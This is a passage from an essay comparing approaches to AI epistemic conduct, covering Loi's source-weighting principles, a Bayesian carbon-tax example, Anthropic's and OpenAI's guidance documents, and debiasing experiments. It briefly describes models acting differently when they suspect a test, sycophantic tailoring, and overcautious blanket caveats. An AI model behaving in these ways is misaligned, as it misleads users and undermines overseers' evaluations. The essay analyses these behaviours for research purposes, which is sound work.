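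To choose the procedures, Loi adapts a test from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A rule passes if nobody who wants shared inquiry to work could reasonably reject it. Overconfidence fails because it misleads people, and constant hedging fails because people can't use the answers. Confirmation bias is harder to judge. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think human reasoning evolved for argument, so a biased advocate can be useful when opponents attack the weak points in the advocate's case. But the bias does harm when nobody pushes back, as often happens when a trusting user talks to a chatbot.

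Loi derives eight principles from the test:

| Principle | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Show its stated reasons, its evidence and its judgments about sources |
| Costly signal crediting | Give testimony more weight when it cost the speaker something and the cost is a reason to trust it |
| Challenge-responsiveness | Answer objections with reasons |
| Revisability | Change its rules for good reasons but not under social pressure |
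| Calibration | Express neither more nor less confidence than the evidence supports |
| Provenance | Show whether a claim came from training, inference, the conversation or a search |
| Representation fairness | Describe disagreements without distorting any side |
| Gaming resistance | Give the same judgment when someone words the same case differently |

He adds four "orientations", things a system should try to find out about testimony: what position the source would be expected to take, what the source loses by departing from it, which parts of the claim the system can check directly, and how well placed the source is to know the rest. The system has to base the expected position on a documented record, because if it used stereotypes, it would keep misjudging the groups it already misunderstands.

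### A conservative case for a carbon tax

One of Loi's examples is a conservative policy institute that argues for a carbon tax. Suppose the institute argues in a report that a tax leads firms to cut emissions wherever that is cheapest, and adds that one country's tax cut emissions by a tenth. An AI system can check the reasoning for itself, but if the data behind the figure are unpublished, it has to consider who is vouching for them.

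The table uses made-up chances that each source would publish the figure:

| Source | Chance of publishing if true | Chance of publishing if false | Weight in decibans | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative institute | 30% | 5% | 7.8 | 86% |
| Environmental group | 95% | 60% | 2.0 | 61% |
| Conservative institute whose donors would profit from the tax | 30% | 25% | 0.8 | 55% |
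| Report in the institute's name that may be a forgery | 37% | 14.5% | 4.1 | 72% |

As in the nuclear plant example, the unexpected source provides the stronger evidence. That advantage nearly disappears if the donors would profit, since the institute then has a motive to publish either way. Loi notes that speakers sometimes make a damaging admission because it wins trust, so an admission that appears to harm the speaker needs checking. If there is a 10% chance that somebody circulates a fake report whether or not the figure is true, the weight of the evidence roughly halves, as the last row shows.

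None of these numbers affects whether the reasoning about cheap cuts is sound. Under Loi's rules, a good answer would separately assess the quality of the argument, the credibility of the institute, and the chance that the institute wrote the report. In one of his exploratory runs, Claude Sonnet 4 rated a carbon tax argument with a single number, which was 0.70 when the argument was attributed to a Green politician and 0.65 when it was attributed to the fiscal conservative Christian Lindner.

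### The case for fixed rules

Loi considers a more sophisticated Platonic constitution that lists rules about when sources count. One rule might be to give extra weight to anyone who argues against their own interests. He objects that how much people lose by doing so differs between institutions and political positions, so a uniform rule would often be wrong and a complete list would be endless.

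A defender of the Platonic side can reply that a rule may stay fixed while its inputs vary. Bayes' rule produced every row of the carbon tax table without a special clause for donors or forgeries. Loi himself places Bayesian updating in the philosophical tradition behind the Platonic approach, and it has never required ignoring sources. Estimating the chances is the difficult part, and a Liberal system would have to do that too.

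Fixed rules are also easier to audit. Loi allows two systems that follow his principles to reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and accepts that a rating which changes with the source isn't by itself a violation. It could therefore be hard to prove that a system had broken the principle about costly signals. Discretion also helps manipulators, because a propagandist who knows that a system gives more weight to surprising sources can present a message as coming from one.

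I think this reply refutes the claim that rules can't handle sources, but a system still needs procedures. Nobody has a record of how often think tanks publish false figures, and a system that picks its own numbers can use Bayes' rule to justify almost any conclusion. It needs to show where the numbers came from, as Loi's principles of transparency and provenance require. In mixed cases, Loi would also judge the logic without regard to the source and consider the source only for premises that rest on testimony. A constitution could therefore specify how to combine evidence and leave the estimates open to challenge.

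### What developers have written

Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the essay on human-like philosophy, also helped Amanda Askell write *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. They faced a similar choice between rules and judgment. They say that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate, while judgment can adapt to situations nobody foresaw. They generally prefer judgment, but they think rules make most sense where errors are severe, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation.

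They also worry about what a model learns from a narrow rule. If developers trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. A rule about evidence, such as adding a caveat to every medical answer, could also teach a model to protect itself, and its caveats would not show how unsure it was.

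A guide to Claude's constitution, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, lists the constitution's standards of honesty. These include being truthful, calibrated and non-manipulative, and not being deliberately vague to avoid controversy ("epistemic cowardice"). Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even where official bodies take a different position. They expect Claude to trust a well-established programming tool more than an unreliable website. On political questions, Claude should give balanced information and generally keep its opinions to itself unless asked.

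OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, which includes strengthening people's ability to understand things and choose for themselves.

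Human agency also limits how a model may disagree with its user. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT should point out consequences that a user has overlooked and help them reconsider, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. For example, GPT could warn Anna and Ruth's father about the dangers of waiting, but it couldn't book the operation because it predicted he would eventually agree.

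Mowshowitz also describes a new rule that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless told otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation. Under this rule, the model can still believe that it is probably in a test, but it must not act on that belief in ways that would do damage if it were wrong.

OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. Users can override a "user-level" principle by saying so explicitly, while even an implicit hint can override a "guideline". *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that OpenAI made "Seek the truth together" one of the Spec's main headings in early 2025. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists avoiding lies, avoiding sycophancy and taking an objective point of view as user-level principles in that version. Expressing uncertainty was only a guideline. If a father wrote "just tell me in one word", the model might therefore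 have left out the warning that its answer was uncertain.

The table compares the main guidance on each of the five epistemic choices:

| Choice | Loi's principles | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to look for | The source's usual position and the cost of departing from it | Mostly left to judgment | Context about what the user wants |
| What to count as evidence | Sources count for testimony but not for proofs | Reliable tools more than poor websites | Conversations and memories can show what the user intends |
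| How much weight to give it | More for costly testimony, with no figures | Evidence can outweigh official positions, with no figures | Objectivity by default, with no figures |
| When to stop | Not covered | Mostly left to judgment | Ask when a request is unclear |
| How confidently to speak | As confidently as the evidence supports | As confidently as the evidence supports, without deliberate vagueness | Truthfully about what is uncertain |

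The developers are most specific about how a model should speak and least specific about how it should search for evidence. This made sense for chatbots that answered from memory, but agents now choose their own tests and sources. In the button game, longer reasoning improved the models' search much less than their conclusions, so guidance might help most with search. The October 2026 revision may have moved slightly away from guiding search, since OpenAI removed a section called "Be curious" when it retired its style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that curiosity is more than a matter of style.

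He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do when the considerations conflict. An example about evidence would be more useful if, say, a reliable source contradicted a well-known fact.

### Letting users set some of the rules

People also differ in what they want from an answer. Clark and colleagues studied the instructions people write for chatbots and share online, such as requests to cite reputable sources or include several perspectives. Users pass these prompts on because they trust one another, rather than because of evidence that the prompts work. Clark and colleagues also examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's products and policies in 2025 and found no adequate way for users to specify such preferences or check whether a model had followed them.

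Under one proposal, each user would have an epistemic profile with three parts. A number from 0 to 1 records whether the user cares more about avoiding false claims or about not missing true ones. A ranking shows which ways of presenting an answer the user prefers, and a list of switches turns aids such as citations on or off. A mismatch between the profile and how the system delivers information counts as a problem when it exceeds a set limit.

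Users can thus set how much weight the system gives to each of James's two aims, knowing the truth and avoiding error. If a user thinks a false claim does four times as much harm as a true one does good, the system should include a claim only if its probability *p* is above 80%, because the expected good, *p*, exceeds the expected harm, 4(1 − *p*), only above that point. For a user who weighs the harm and the good equally, the threshold is 50%. A claim with a 70% chance of being true would appear only in the second user's answer, but either user could ask about it and be told the same 70%.

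That setting is compatible with a common standard because it changes what the system reports without changing its conclusions. A request to believe only one newspaper, or to give vaccine trials half their normal weight, would change the 70% itself. Clark and colleagues recognise that following every preference would lead to sycophancy, and say that systems shouldn't tailor answers at the expense of everything else. A developer could let users choose thresholds, formats and the amount of detail, while keeping the weight given to evidence the same for everyone.

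Settings that are harmless for the user can still mislead other people. If Ruth set the system to mention only likely findings and then showed its summary to her father, he wouldn't know that she had filtered out a one in five chance of cancer. The summary would have to state the setting. Features that users want also don't always help them. Clark and colleagues cite research in which people trusted an answer more when it had citations, even random ones.

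### Instructions and evidence records

Once developers have chosen a rule, the easiest way to apply it is to put it in the prompt. In the binder scenarios, a ledger of facts and a written rule made Qwen3.5-27B rely much more on track records but hardly changed how a smaller model used them.

An instruction can also make matters worse. Huang and colleagues tried debiasing instructions on three models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and divided the biases into four families:

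| Family | Example | Change with debiasing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Choosing whichever option comes first | 40.5% better |
| Social | Using a stereotype when the text doesn't give the answer | 5.9% better |
| Information processing | Preferring a product because of its place in the list | About 1% worse |
| Judgment | Letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate | 4.4% worse |

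The large improvement in the top row is hard to interpret because a higher score doesn't always mean less bias. A model gets the best possible score if it chooses the first option exactly half the time, but a model that answered at random would choose it only 36.8% of the time and score 0.74 out of 1.

### Training on a Bayesian program's guesses

Developers can also train a model on the answers of a program that follows Bayes' rule. Linlu Qiu and colleagues at Google and MIT did this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). In their main task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, learns which flight the user preferred, and tries again with new flights. Over several rounds, it should work out how much the user cares about features such as price and duration.

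The Bayesian program starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities after every choice. For example, each time the user picks a cheap, slow flight, the program raises the probability that they care mainly about price. The untrained language models improved little after the first round.

Qiu and colleagues trained some models on the program's recommendations and others on the flights the user really preferred. The program's recommendations were the better training material, even though they were sometimes wrong. After one round, nobody can know all of a user's preferences, so the right answer often goes beyond the evidence, while the program's guess is what a careful reasoner would conclude from the evidence so far. The models trained on these guesses came much closer to the program's accuracy. They also improved at recommending hotels and products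 in an online shop, which they hadn't trained on.

Those new tasks still resembled the old one, since in each a user with stable preferences chose among a few options with known features. The method also requires someone to write the Bayesian program for the problem, and nobody can yet do that for most questions in history or medicine. A model might also learn starting probabilities from its training data and apply them where they don't hold, as Igoe and colleagues' forecasting models may have done after training on data in which half of the hypotheses were true.

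### Changing a model's internal activity

Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce bias without retraining or instructing the model. While a model reads a prompt, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers for pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it, and calculated the average difference. They then subtracted a multiple of this difference while the model was answering new questions, a technique called activation steering:

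new activity = original activity − strength × average difference

At the best settings, steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% in Llama and Qwen. Llama's average score on 25 tests of general ability fell by less than one percentage point. Qwen's fell by 19.0 points when the researchers steered it against judgment biases and by 10.8 when they steered it against information-processing biases. The gains may be somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best of 93 combinations of strength and layer for each family of biases, with 100 questions per family.

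The more serious problem is that subtracting a random direction worked nearly as well. The learned directions reduced bias by only 1.6% more. A direction learned from one family of biases was also about as effective on the others. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the directions capture something general about bias, but almost any disturbance might make a model less likely to follow its usual pattern. If so, steering would reduce some errors without improving how the model treats evidence.

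A successful intervention could also train in the wrong rule if the developer has labelled sound reasoning as bias. For the judgment family, the discouraging prompt included the claim that similar past cases "do not reliably predict future performance". They often do, and a doctor who took this advice literally would neglect base rates.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Choice it changes | Size of the change | Effect on new tasks |
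|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger and rule in the prompt | How much weight to give a source's record | From 1 point to 64 in one model, almost none in a smaller one | Only where the prompt includes them |
| Ledger alone | How much weight to give a source's record | From 1 point to 25 | Only where someone supplies the facts |
| Training on tests that models proposed under Think-in-Opposites | What to look for | Success nearly tripled for Qwen3-8B | Partly carried over to finding blickets |
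| Training on forecast scores | How confidently to speak | Brier score from 0.334 to 0.193 | Kept much of the gain in calibration but little in telling true claims from false |
| Bayesian teaching | How much weight to give each new choice | Much closer to the Bayesian program | Carried over to hotels and online shopping |
| Activation steering | How much irrelevant cues affect an answer | 26% to 32% fewer biased answers | Worked across families of bias, but so did random directions |

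The effect sizes aren't comparable across experiments, because each used its own models and measure. For developers who can retrain a model, Bayesian teaching has the best evidence that it changes how the model responds to a series of observations, at least where the possible answers are known. Users who can't retrain the model can only change the prompt, and should test whether an instruction works on the model they use.

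None of these experiments measured when a model stops looking for evidence. The closest thing to a stopping rule is the 80% threshold in Takahara and Mizoguchi's protocol, which doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be.
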